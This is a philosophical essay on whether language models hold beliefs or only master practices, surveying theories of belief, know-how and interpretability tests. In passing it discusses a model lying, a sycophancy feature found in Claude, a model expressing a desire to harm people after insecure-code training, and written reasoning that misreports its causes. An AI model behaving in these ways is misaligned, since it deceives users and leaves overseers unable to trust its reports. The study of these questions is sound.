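# Whether language models acquire practices or propositional beliefs from human text

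## The question and the background it needs

A large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of human writing to continue a piece of text. That writing records what people take to be true, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. It also records how people do things in words, such as greeting, apologising, bargaining, proving theorems and correcting one another. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model acquires propositional beliefs from this writing, mastery of practices, or some of each. A propositional belief is a lasting state of taking something to be true that can be used in inference, speech and action. A practice is a shared activity that has standards of correctness and that people learn mainly by joining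 in or by example.

When asked for the capital of France, a current language model answers Paris, whether the question comes up in a quiz, in Spanish, or halfway through planning a rail trip. The obvious explanation is that the model has stored a proposition and retrieves it when needed. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and other words could express the same one.

Suppose a user whose father has died pastes in a colleague's message of condolence and asks for help answering it. The model writes her a line of sympathy, then drafts four short sentences that thank the colleague, mention his remark about her father's garden, and leave out jokes, exclamation marks and office business. We could try to explain this reply by a stored proposition, such as the etiquette-book advice that replies to condolences should be short, grateful and plain. But many people who write good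 replies have never put that rule into words, and it does not determine how warm to be with a colleague as opposed to a cousin.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a question-answering program that looks up the statement about Paris in a database, so the stored statement clearly explains the answer. A neural network has no such database. It computes its answers using a large set of numbers, and anyone who thinks a proposition is stored in them has to explain what that would mean.

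### How text becomes an assistant

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network receives stretches of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given "To be or not to", a good network assigns a high probability to "be" (the example is from Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). An optimisation procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over web pages, books, articles and computer code, often totalling trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but is unreliable at following instructions.

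The procedure adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion of them. They don't change after training, whatever text a user enters. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, using its parameters. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the difference with the words "Michael Jordan plays". The activations at "Jordan" combine the two names, and the parameters supply the link with basketball learned in training. The result is passed to "plays", where the network predicts "basketball" as the next word.

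This matters for belief because beliefs last. If a network has a lasting state of taking Paris to be the capital of France, that state must be in the parameters, since nothing else in the network persists from one conversation to the next. Activations could at most show that state being used. The remark about the father's garden, by contrast, exists in the text of the conversation and in the activations that text produces, and it does not change the parameters.

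Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on selected prompts with good responses, which teach it the format and norms of conversation. They then train it on people's rankings of alternative responses, so that helpful, honest and harmless ones become more likely. The leading models also go through a stage that teaches them to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Pretraining and post-training each contribute to both opening cases. Pretraining text contains the fact about Paris and many condolence letters. Post-training rewards accurate answers, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly.

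The pretraining task does not separate facts from manners. It rewards the network in the same way for predicting "Paris" in an atlas and for predicting "loss" after "I was so sorry to hear of your". Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good predictions can require a lot. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a network needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a web forum discussion, it needs some model of the participants' goals and styles. In one of their examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing that passage requires keeping track of what Linda does not know and understanding how people undermine one another with faint praise. Factual text also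 combines the two, since an encyclopaedia entry both reports a fact and shows how people write encyclopaedia entries.

Some philosophers think that the training task limits what a model could believe. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if models have any implicit beliefs at all, these concern statistical correlations between tokens. Any belief behind the answer "Paris" would then be about the word and its neighbours, not the city. Millière and Buckner warn against a related inference, which they call the redescription fallacy, in which people conclude from a network's pretraining on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. People who reason this way ignore post-training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of it. Millière and Buckner do allow that next-token prediction looks ill-suited, on its face, to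 giving internal states the job of representing the world. One reply, which they attribute to Mollo and Millière, is that post-training can give them that job because it favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers.

### Whose belief it would be

The word "model" commonly refers to either the network or the assistant character, the speaker that a post-trained network presents in conversation. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They consider it risky to credit the network with beliefs or goals, but sensible to discuss what a character believes, and they discuss the Assistant in the same way.

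Attributing beliefs to the network can easily give different results from attributing them to its characters. A network that elsewhere names Paris as the capital of France can write "Lyon" in a scene where a muddled schoolboy answers the question. If beliefs belong to the network, we have to explain why that line doesn't count against its belief about Paris, but if they belong to characters, the boy is wrong, the Assistant is right, and there is no conflict to explain. The condolence reply adds another voice, that of the bereaved user. The line telling the colleague that his memory of the garden meant a great deal is supposed to express her belief.

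It is unclear how much of a system's behaviour the character accounts for. Marks and colleagues describe two opposed pictures and do not choose between them. In one, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask; in the other, it resembles a simulation engine that only works out what the Assistant would probably do. *Many Are My Names* (2026) looked for the character inside one of Google's Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separately interpretable features. The Assistant was the default voice. Four roleplay personas kept a substantial core of Assistant features, while characters in third-party stories lacked that core. The Assistant's traits included offering reassurance and validating the user, so the line of sympathy to the bereaved user fits its default manner.

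Beckmann and Butlin review other candidates that philosophers have proposed for the believer. One is the hardware that runs the network, although a single conversation can move between machines in New York, Texas and California. Another is a "virtual instance", the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread, which can persist even if the operator switches models midway. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these and calls the lasting interlocutor an illusion, arguing that little more than a transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. By their count, Llama 3 70B's prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. A defender of Birch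 could answer that the network can recompute all of these signals from the transcript.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) think that a character arises between user and network, in the conversation itself, and that people have looked for artificial minds in the wrong place. They argue that the character is plausibly real because we can predict the conversation efficiently by crediting it with beliefs and desires, whereas a description of the underlying computation would be too unwieldy to use.

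To decide whether there is a belief, we first need to specify who or what would hold it, because that determines what counts as evidence. Suppose the Assistant sincerely answers the same question with "Paris" for one user and "Lyon" for another, in separate conversations. If the network is the believer, it has contradicted itself, but if each conversation has its own believer, two believers disagree, as two people might.

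Part of this can be measured. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social-science experiments. They asked about each case in 16 ways, used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. They then let models start reasoning, split the run into branches, and compared the beliefs they elicited along each branch. Beliefs changed during the reasoning, so an individual instance can hold a degree of belief that the base model does not share. All of these cases concern an uncertain yes-or-no question described in the prompt, rather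 than a settled fact such as the capital of France.

### Four answers

On the *practice-only view*, language models learn practices, and stating facts is one of them. A model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because that is the correct response to the question, and it words a reply to condolences the way it does because that is how people reply to them. On this view, neither response depends on the model believing that something is true.

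The *belief view* holds that models store propositional beliefs, which explain much of their competence. On this view, a model that answers "Paris" draws on the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and a model that writes a condolence letter to a colleague draws on beliefs about bereavement, colleagues and what such a letter should contain. Goldstein and Levinstein come close to this view in their work on internal representations, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have dispositions to act.

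The *mixed view* is that models have beliefs on some matters and only know-how or tacit knowledge on others. Tacit knowledge is an internal state that systematically explains a competence, whether or not its holder can state its content. A simple way to draw the line is to credit a model with a belief about Paris and a skill at offering condolences. But the line could fall elsewhere, since Budding argues that networks may hold even facts like the one about Paris tacitly.

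According to the *deflationary view*, whether a model has beliefs depends only on whether it is useful to describe it that way, and there is no further fact to discover. People can fairly say that a model "believes that Paris is the capital" if this helps them predict its answers. For the condolence reply, it may be more useful to describe the model as having a skill.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is close to the deflationary view. He asks when the word "belief" is apt and declines to say what belief really is. A bare network only maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities, and he finds talk of its beliefs misleading. The word becomes more fitting as engineers add conversation, vision, tools and perhaps a body, because people originally used it for creatures that can go and look whether a pot is full of water and change what they say. Keeling and Street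 also rely on usefulness but draw a realist conclusion from it, so appealing to usefulness does not by itself make someone a deflationist.

Someone can deny that models have beliefs and also deny that they have practices. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that speaking a language means taking on commitments and keeping score of what others are committed and entitled to. The paper argues that people assess models' sentences in this way, but that models keep no score themselves. Someone who accepts that argument can grant that the reply to the colleague is faultless and still deny that the model took part in an exchange of condolences.

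### What turns on the answer

Lying is the plainest example, because to lie is ordinarily to assert what one believes to be false. Smolin and Wilder note that evaluators presuppose beliefs when they define and measure deception. A model that stores the belief about Paris and tells a user "Lyon" may be lying. If the model has only a practice of stating facts, the same answer is a wrong move in that practice. The answer may do as much harm, and training may even have encouraged it, but there is no concealed belief for an investigator to find.

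The answers also differ on how a model could be corrected. If a model's beliefs are separate items, an engineer might hope to change one and have the model draw the consequences. Budding discusses an early experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a network's association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that the tower was in Berlin. The edited network then placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. It is harder to see what edit would correct a practice, such as writing to the bereaved in a slightly too hearty tone. Developers change conduct with examples and rewards, and the effects can spread. Marks and colleagues recount how training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people.

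Another question is whether a model has the kind of mind that holds views, which is narrower than whether it is conscious. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, sets consciousness aside and treats belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, which depend little on how a system works inside. He suggests that models may warrant such concepts to a limited degree. If so, a plain yes or no would not answer the question. The question also matters for ethics. Beckmann and Butlin observe that people must identify the entity that would receive protection before they can decide whether it deserves any. They cite Register's point that the entity also needs reasonably coherent desires or values, since without them it has no coherent interests to harm.

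## What it takes to believe a proposition

Whether a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France depends partly on what belief requires. Philosophers disagree about the requirements, but most would accept that someone who believes a proposition relies on it in reasoning, speech and action. For example, a woman who believes that the last train leaves at 23:10 will say so if asked, leave in time to catch it, and conclude that a friend who stays until midnight will need a taxi.

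Other states can look like belief from the outside. An engineer designing a footbridge accepts that a hundred heavy people will stand on it at once and bases her calculations on that, though she doubts it will ever happen. Supposing is briefer than accepting. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of supposing that it is raining in order to work out that, if it is, the match will be off. Imagining something false is not a mistake, but believing it is. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use the example of imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant. If you falsely believed this, your belief would be defective even if it made you more confident in the kitchen. People also often say things they don't believe, as actors, liars and polite guests do.

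A language model can write sentences based on an assumption or as part of a fiction. If a user tells it to assume that the trains are on strike, it plans the journey by coach. If a user wants a scene with a muddled schoolboy, it writes that the capital of France is Lyon. Both responses use declarative sentences, as a sincere answer does, so nobody can infer a model's beliefs from its statements alone.

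A person stores some beliefs and readily infers others when asked. Chalmers observes that a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Anyone who believes this will also agree at once that Nairobi is not the capital of France, though hardly anyone has had that thought before. If we count everything of this kind as a belief, the list never ends, since a person who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. It seems better to say that she stored the belief about Paris and inferred the rest. An engineer who edited one stored belief in a model would still have to edit separately anything that the model had stored rather than inferred from it.

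### Three theories of belief

Representationalists hold that to believe a proposition is to have an internal representation with that content that functions as a belief. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation is something like a sentence in a language of thought. The inner sentence "the door is locked" can be a belief or a wish, depending on how it is used. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a view of this kind today. On their account, as Millière and Buckner describe it, the simplest sort of inference moves from one language-like representation to another by a logical rule that applies regardless of what the representations are about. A disposition to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" would not qualify, because it depends on those particular words.

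Some AI systems have beliefs of roughly this kind by design. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes language agents, which are programs that surround a language model with a memory of plain English sentences. The program feeds some of these sentences to the model as beliefs and others as desires or plans, and the paper holds that a sentence is one of the agent's beliefs because it plays this role. Anyone can find out what such an agent believes about Paris by reading its memory. For the network itself, a representationalist has to find out whether it contains anything like these stored sentences.

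Dispositionalists think a person can believe something without having an inner sentence that states it. On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to match, closely enough, the profile of someone who believes it. The profile of someone who believes that the last train leaves at 23:10 includes saying so, hurrying, being surprised by an empty platform, and drawing the obvious conclusions. People can match a profile partially, and then there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they hold the belief.

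Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. Dennett's interpreter treats the system as a rational agent and checks whether doing so predicts its behaviour. Davidson's interpreter must use behaviour alone to work out what a speaker means and believes at the same time, and can start only by assuming that most of her beliefs are true. David Lewis posed a similar problem about an imaginary man called Karl but allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about him, including facts about his brain. Chalmers thinks that AI researchers now face a version of Lewis's problem with better data, since they can inspect every weight and activation of a network, while nobody can inspect Karl's brain that way.

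Suppose a model has complete mastery of the practice of stating facts. It gives the right answer in any wording, withdraws claims when shown to be wrong, cites good sources, sees what follows from what it has said, and admits ignorance where it should. On the practice-only view, the model has this mastery but not the belief. A dispositionalist will say that these abilities make up most of what believing is, and that all the model could still lack is the relevant feelings and the right behavior outside conversation. If it always told users that Paris was the capital of France but booked them tickets to Lyon whenever they needed to visit a French ministry, it would poorly match the dispositions of someone who believes that Paris is the capital. As for feelings, Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief\*", to set aside questions about consciousness.

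Interpretationists reach a similar verdict for different reasons, but they have to check that no rival interpretation does better. For example, the hypothesis that the model gives whatever answer the user seems to want might predict its answers more accurately than any set of beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this concern in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), asking whether a model's outputs are stable enough for beliefs and goals to be the best explanation of them. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, Chalmers takes that to suggest a false belief rather than the absence of one.

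For a representationalist, even perfect mastery does not settle whether a system believes what it says. Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's thought experiment of a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a gigantic list of all possible exchanges. Blockhead says all the right things about Paris, but representationalists deny that it believes any of them. A dispositionalist must either find some disposition that Blockhead lacks or accept that it believes them. Actual language models differ from Blockhead because they write text that was not in their training data and have a limited capacity for memorising, so they must have something more compact than a list. That something need not consist of propositions, since a large collection of rough rules of thumb would also take less room.

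The practice-only view is most distinctive when it comes with a demanding theory of belief. Someone who thinks that belief is a pattern of behaviour, and that models master fact-stating but believe nothing, has to say which part of the pattern the models lack.

### Shanahan's case against belief

The best-known argument that a bare model has no beliefs comes from Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*. In his example Alice asks her partner Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and because Bob is often wrong about such things, she then asks a simple chatbot. Both answer Burundi. Shanahan thinks that Alice may casually say that both of them knew, but that the word does not apply to the chatbot in its full sense. In steps, his reasoning about the network behind the chatbot runs roughly as follows:

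1. All that a bare model does, at a fundamental level, is predict which tokens are likely to follow others.
2. Some of the sequences that it predicts state propositions, but their special relation to truth is apparent only to people.
3. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can tell truth from falsehood, and this requires an ability to revise beliefs in the light of evidence from the world.
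4. A bare model has no access to the world, and no other outside standard, such as the agreement of other speakers, by which to check its sentences.
5. So a bare model has no beliefs.

A bare model predicts tokens, but that leaves open how it does so, as Millière and Buckner point out in describing the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it produced humans who can track the truth, at least in some domains and some of the time. Shanahan anticipates a reply like this. He grants that training may produce unexpected internal mechanisms, but says that these "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences that the model predicts. The "cannot" seems unsupported, since the best way to continue mostly correct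 arithmetic is to work out the answers.

Shanahan also argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. Someone who knows that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't thereby know a fact, because "twinkle, twinkle little" doesn't state one. He is right, and a correct completion shouldn't by itself be treated as knowledge. But this doesn't rule out that a network predicts "Burundi" *because* it has stored where Burundi is.

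Shanahan's claim that propositions are nothing special to the model rests on three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". People see a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line of verse, but Shanahan says that these differences are invisible at the level of what the model does. That may be true for a single phrase, but a network that missed the differences would predict several pages of text badly, because articles on Armstrong go on to cite mission records and articles on Frodo cite chapters. However, a network could distinguish history from fantasy without being able to distinguish true historical claims from false ones.

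If a believer must be able to revise its beliefs, the revisions may not need to last. A man with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories, still believes that he grew up in Leeds. He can take in a correction during a conversation, but he loses it afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein's discussion of learning within a prompt suggests that a language model with fixed weights is in much the same position. Shanahan could reply that the man acquired his beliefs by living in the world and checking things, and that the model never did.

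The remaining premise, that the model lacks access to the world, seems to me the hardest to dismiss. Text about Burundi exists because people have been there and drawn maps, so the country has an indirect causal path to the model's weights, and most Europeans' beliefs about Burundi also come from text. But pretraining corrects the network only against the text, so if every atlas carried the same misprint, the network would be rewarded for reproducing it.

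The premise also covers only the bare model. Shanahan considers a larger system that regularly consults Wikipedia and updates itself to match, and he concedes that talk of belief becomes "more compelling" there. He still thinks that Alice, the person in his example, does more than adjust a model of word sequences when she looks up Burundi. Many assistants now routinely search the web and run code, so his conclusion applies to a smaller share of the systems people talk to than it did in 2022.

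In his 2024 note, Shanahan regrets some of his earlier wording and wants readers to take it as a claim about when the word "belief" is apt. He also puts more weight on a different reason, which is that a bare model is passive, and he thinks belief is tied to behaviour. He is still happy to speak of the knowledge encoded in such a model. On this reading, the argument is harder to refute, because finding an internal marker for truth would not show that the word "belief" was apt. The argument also rules out less, because someone who attributes beliefs to a web-searching assistant could agree with Shanahan about every fact and differ only on how many caveats to attach to the word.

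### From knowing to believing

People say quite naturally that language models know things, and this suggests a short argument on the other side:

1. Models reliably give the correct answer when asked for the capital of France, and to many other questions.
2. So they know that Paris is the capital of France.
3. Whoever knows something believes it.
4. So they believe that Paris is the capital of France.

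Hofweber and colleagues set out this argument, call it the easiest way to show that models have beliefs, and then reject it as "too simple to be persuasive". They object to the step from reliable answers to knowledge. We can learn what a word means from a dictionary, or which animals passed in the night from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows these things. If we can learn p from something, that shows only that it carries the information that p.

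A defender of the argument could answer that a dictionary's reader has to look up the word and apply the definition, whereas a model planning a rail trip itself applies the fact about Paris. This difference is real, but a satellite navigation system also applies its stored information that a street is one-way, and most people would hesitate to say that it knows the street is one-way.

The claim that a model "reliably" states a fact can rest on very little evidence. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common test in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it fills in one blank correctly. A model can pass by completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and then give "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded.

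Few philosophers dispute that knowing implies believing. (The usual counterexample is a nervous pupil who gives the right date while convinced that he is guessing.) But this principle may not help show that a language model has beliefs. Fierro and colleagues compare five definitions of knowledge, four of which include belief: true belief within a coherent system of beliefs, belief with a justification, belief that results from intellectual virtue, and belief that leads to correct predictions. Anyone who uses one of these four has to establish that the model believes something before concluding that it knows it, so inferring the belief from the knowledge is circular.

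Timothy Williamson's view is the exception, because it takes knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it. Defenders of the argument could therefore use his view to infer belief from knowledge, but they would still want a test for knowledge that doesn't mention belief. Fierro and colleagues translate his view into the condition that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and they were not aware of anyone who had identified one in a language model. On the loosest interpretation, the bank contains everything the model outputs, including its mistakes.

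Hofweber and colleagues' own argument starts from the difference between believing and imagining. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief fails as a belief. The standard for a pretrained model's internal states is instead how well they help the model match its training text. An accurate internal model of the world would only be a means to that end, and a simpler, inaccurate one that predicted the text better would be no worse for being false. They conclude that pretrained models do not generally have beliefs, even if their states represent the world.

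They think that post-training can change this because, much as Mollo and Millière argue, it favours internal states that contribute to truthful answers. Those states may then become beliefs. Connecting a camera to the model might have the same effect, and so might training it on text that developers chose for its truth, but not on text that is true by luck.

Hofweber and colleagues disagree with Shanahan about post-training, which he considered in 2022 and thought made little difference. He imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. A raw model continues "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity, but after raters have rewarded neutrality, it continues with "well-known politician". Shanahan thinks the model is still predicting likely words, but now they must be words that raters would approve of. Hofweber and colleagues admit the difficulty,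 since raters reward what they themselves believe to be true. But schoolteachers also reward what they believe to be true, and their pupils still acquire beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

A more serious worry is that the account makes belief depend on history. Two networks could learn from the same text and end up with the same weights, even though the first network's developers selected the text for truth and whoever gathered it for the second didn't care whether it was true. The two would behave identically in every situation, yet on this account only the first could have beliefs. Philosophers who explain what a state represents by what training or evolution selected it to do will accept this result, but dispositionalists won't.

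For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strong they are. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities that it gives to all the ways of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Call this as(p), and call the total for all the ways of dissenting ds(p). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

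If a model gives 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and the remaining 0.25 to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot say", its credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. Dividing by 0.75 excludes the evasions, which would otherwise make the belief look weaker than it is. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the method would fail for a model that had learned to lie. Millière and Buckner report a more general objection from Keeling and Street, that nobody has shown how to get from the probability of a word to a degree of belief in a proposition. A defender of the practice-only view would say that the formula measures how likely the model is to give a certain kind of reply, and that there is nothing else to measure.

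### Four conditions on an internal state

Economists can pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting what they actually believe. They might ask a forecaster for her credence x that it will rain, and pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² if it doesn't. She then expects to earn most by reporting her actual credence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also thought in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though this is less true of assistants that carry out long tasks. They propose looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and they give four conditions that such a state should meet, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

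Suppose researchers have found a pattern of activations that they take to mean "true". The accuracy condition requires the pattern to be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. A pattern that appears as often for "Paris is in Peru" as for "Paris is in France" fails. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They limit the condition to settled questions, much as Davidson's interpreter starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving to harder ones, such as monetary policy.

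Coherence requires that the pattern respect logic and meaning. The pattern fails if it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, or if it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true but not "the dog is to the left of the cup". In earlier work, the same two philosophers found that published probes, simple classifiers that read a feature from activations, failed on sentences containing "not". Researchers can test coherence without knowing whether the sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent believer will accept that the number is either even or odd.

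The uniformity condition requires that one method of reading a network's state work across subjects. A pattern that tracked truth in comparisons of numbers but not in sentences about cities would fail it. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this condition partly for researchers' convenience. A network might track truth differently for each subject, and they would then say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Many theories of belief don't require such a representation.

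Finally, the model has to use the state. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model switches to the newspaper, it was relying on that state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may have been accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting the recommendation.

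These conditions borrow from all three theories. Accuracy and coherence come from the interpreters' assumption that a believer is mostly right and mostly consistent. The use condition resembles the representationalist's demand that a belief play the right role, and the actions the state guides are among those a dispositionalist would look for. Meeting all the conditions is much harder than meeting any one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein stress, though, that on any set of sentences researchers can check, truth can coincide with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and accepted by most Westerners.

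They don't discuss a further property that matters for the choice between belief and practice, which is whether an internal marker tracks truth or only what is correct to say. A model that had only mastered the practice of stating facts might have a marker for "correct thing to say". Because that practice requires true statements, the marker would be accurate. It would also be fairly coherent, work across subjects, and certainly guide what the model said. To distinguish it from a marker for truth, researchers would need cases where the correct thing to say may not be true. In an exchange of condolences, for example, "Your memory of his garden meant a great deal to me" may be the right thing to write whether or not it is true.

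### Full attribution and thinner attitudes

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that caution about attributing beliefs to language models is misplaced. They start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers people's questions, and that we recognize its answers in the same way we recognize a colleague's. They then appeal to holism, the idea that mental states and acts come in networks. On this view, nobody can answer a question without understanding it, having some belief about the matter and intending to reply. So if we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answers questions, we are also justified in crediting it with understanding, beliefs and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their conclusion, the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, able to know, believe,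 desire and wonder.

The argument needs no evidence about the network's interior, which will appeal to anyone who thinks we can tell what our friends believe without brain scans. Its weak point is the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers questions. People also say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, to use Shanahan's example, and don't mean it literally. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we take back the remark about the phone when pressed, but go on insisting that ChatGPT answered. Perhaps so, but we might be insisting only that it produced a correct and relevant reply. If answering requires beliefs and intentions, a sceptic can doubt that ChatGPT answers, and if it doesn't require them, we can't infer from its answers that it has beliefs. Holism also allows the opposite inference, since someone convinced that ChatGPT has no desires can conclude from the same connections that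 it doesn't answer questions in the full sense.

Chalmers requires much less. He suggests that researchers look for *generalised propositional attitudes*, which play some of the roles of beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. A thermostat has them because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. A mouse with an internal map of its surroundings has them too, although the map is not made of anything like sentences. He thinks there may be several notions close to "belief", and that some disputes about which of them is the real one are merely verbal.

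Chalmers's proposal is meant to lead to a system that records an AI's attitudes as it works, which he calls thought logging. The log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, then a judgment, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" were both active, the list would not show whether the system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether it had the proposition as a goal or as a belief about what somebody else intends. No existing method produces such a log. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is already in sentences, but it often misreports what led to the answer and leaves a lot out.

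Even a thermostat counts as having generalised attitudes, so finding them in a language model would not by itself support the belief view. We would still need to know which attitudes the model has and how much they explain. Chalmers gives an example that shows how difficult this can be. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers says that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a trait or a disposition rather than to the concept. It is also possible that the model had the explicit goal of being sycophantic. Similarly, a feature that was active whenever a model wrote to bereaved people might correspond to a proposition about how such letters should sound, or to the skill of writing them.

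## Knowing how and knowing that

Someone who knows how to write a good letter of condolence also knows facts, such as that her colleague's father died in March. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) complained that philosophers either ignored know-how or tried to reduce it to knowledge of facts. His examples of know-how include cooking omelettes and behaving at funerals. His opponents, called intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition about how to do it. If they are right, the practice-only view is hard to defend, because on that view language models have skills but no beliefs.

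Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick she can think of. The opponent can recite them all from memory but may still play badly. An intellectualist could object that he has only learned the words and doesn't "really" know these truths. But even if he did know them, he would have to think of the right maxim at the right moment and see how it applied to the position, and he might not know how to do either.

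### The regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, built a general argument on this point. Philosophers still disagree about its exact form. One reconstruction, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, has roughly these premises:

1. Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition (this is intellectualism).
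3. To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must first consider the proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something that one does.

Suppose a man dives into a river to save a drowning child. By the first two premises, he uses his knowledge of some proposition about rescuing people, and by the third, he must consider that proposition before he dives. But considering a proposition is also something he does, so he must know how to do it, which means knowing a second proposition and considering that one beforehand. The second requires a third, and so on without end, so he could never dive in. People do rescue children, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects intellectualism.

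Ryle also points out that considering a proposition can be done well or badly. The rescuer might think of a cooking recipe, so he shows good sense if he thinks of a relevant maxim instead, and Ryle doubts that another maxim could explain that good sense. Maxims are also too general to cover every detail of the case. A similar regress arises for rules and their interpretations. A developer could put an etiquette book's advice on condolences into a model's instructions, but the model would still have to work out how to apply "keep it plain" to a letter in which the colleague had mentioned her father's garden. It would have to do the same with any further instruction about gardens.

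### Carroll's tortoise

Ryle's lecture borrows a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further proposition, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one.

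Lewis Carroll's Tortoise has all the information he needs but doesn't draw the conclusion, and adding a premise only gives him one more thing to accept. Ryle tells the same story about a dull pupil and his teacher, and concludes that knowing a rule of inference is "being able to perform an intelligent operation". People could reason correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of logic.

One reply, which Jason Stanley has defended, is that the pupil can't really understand the premises, because part of understanding "if" is being disposed to infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this relies on a controversial theory of meaning. The reply also seems to concede much of Ryle's view, since understanding a proposition would then include knowing how to reason with it.

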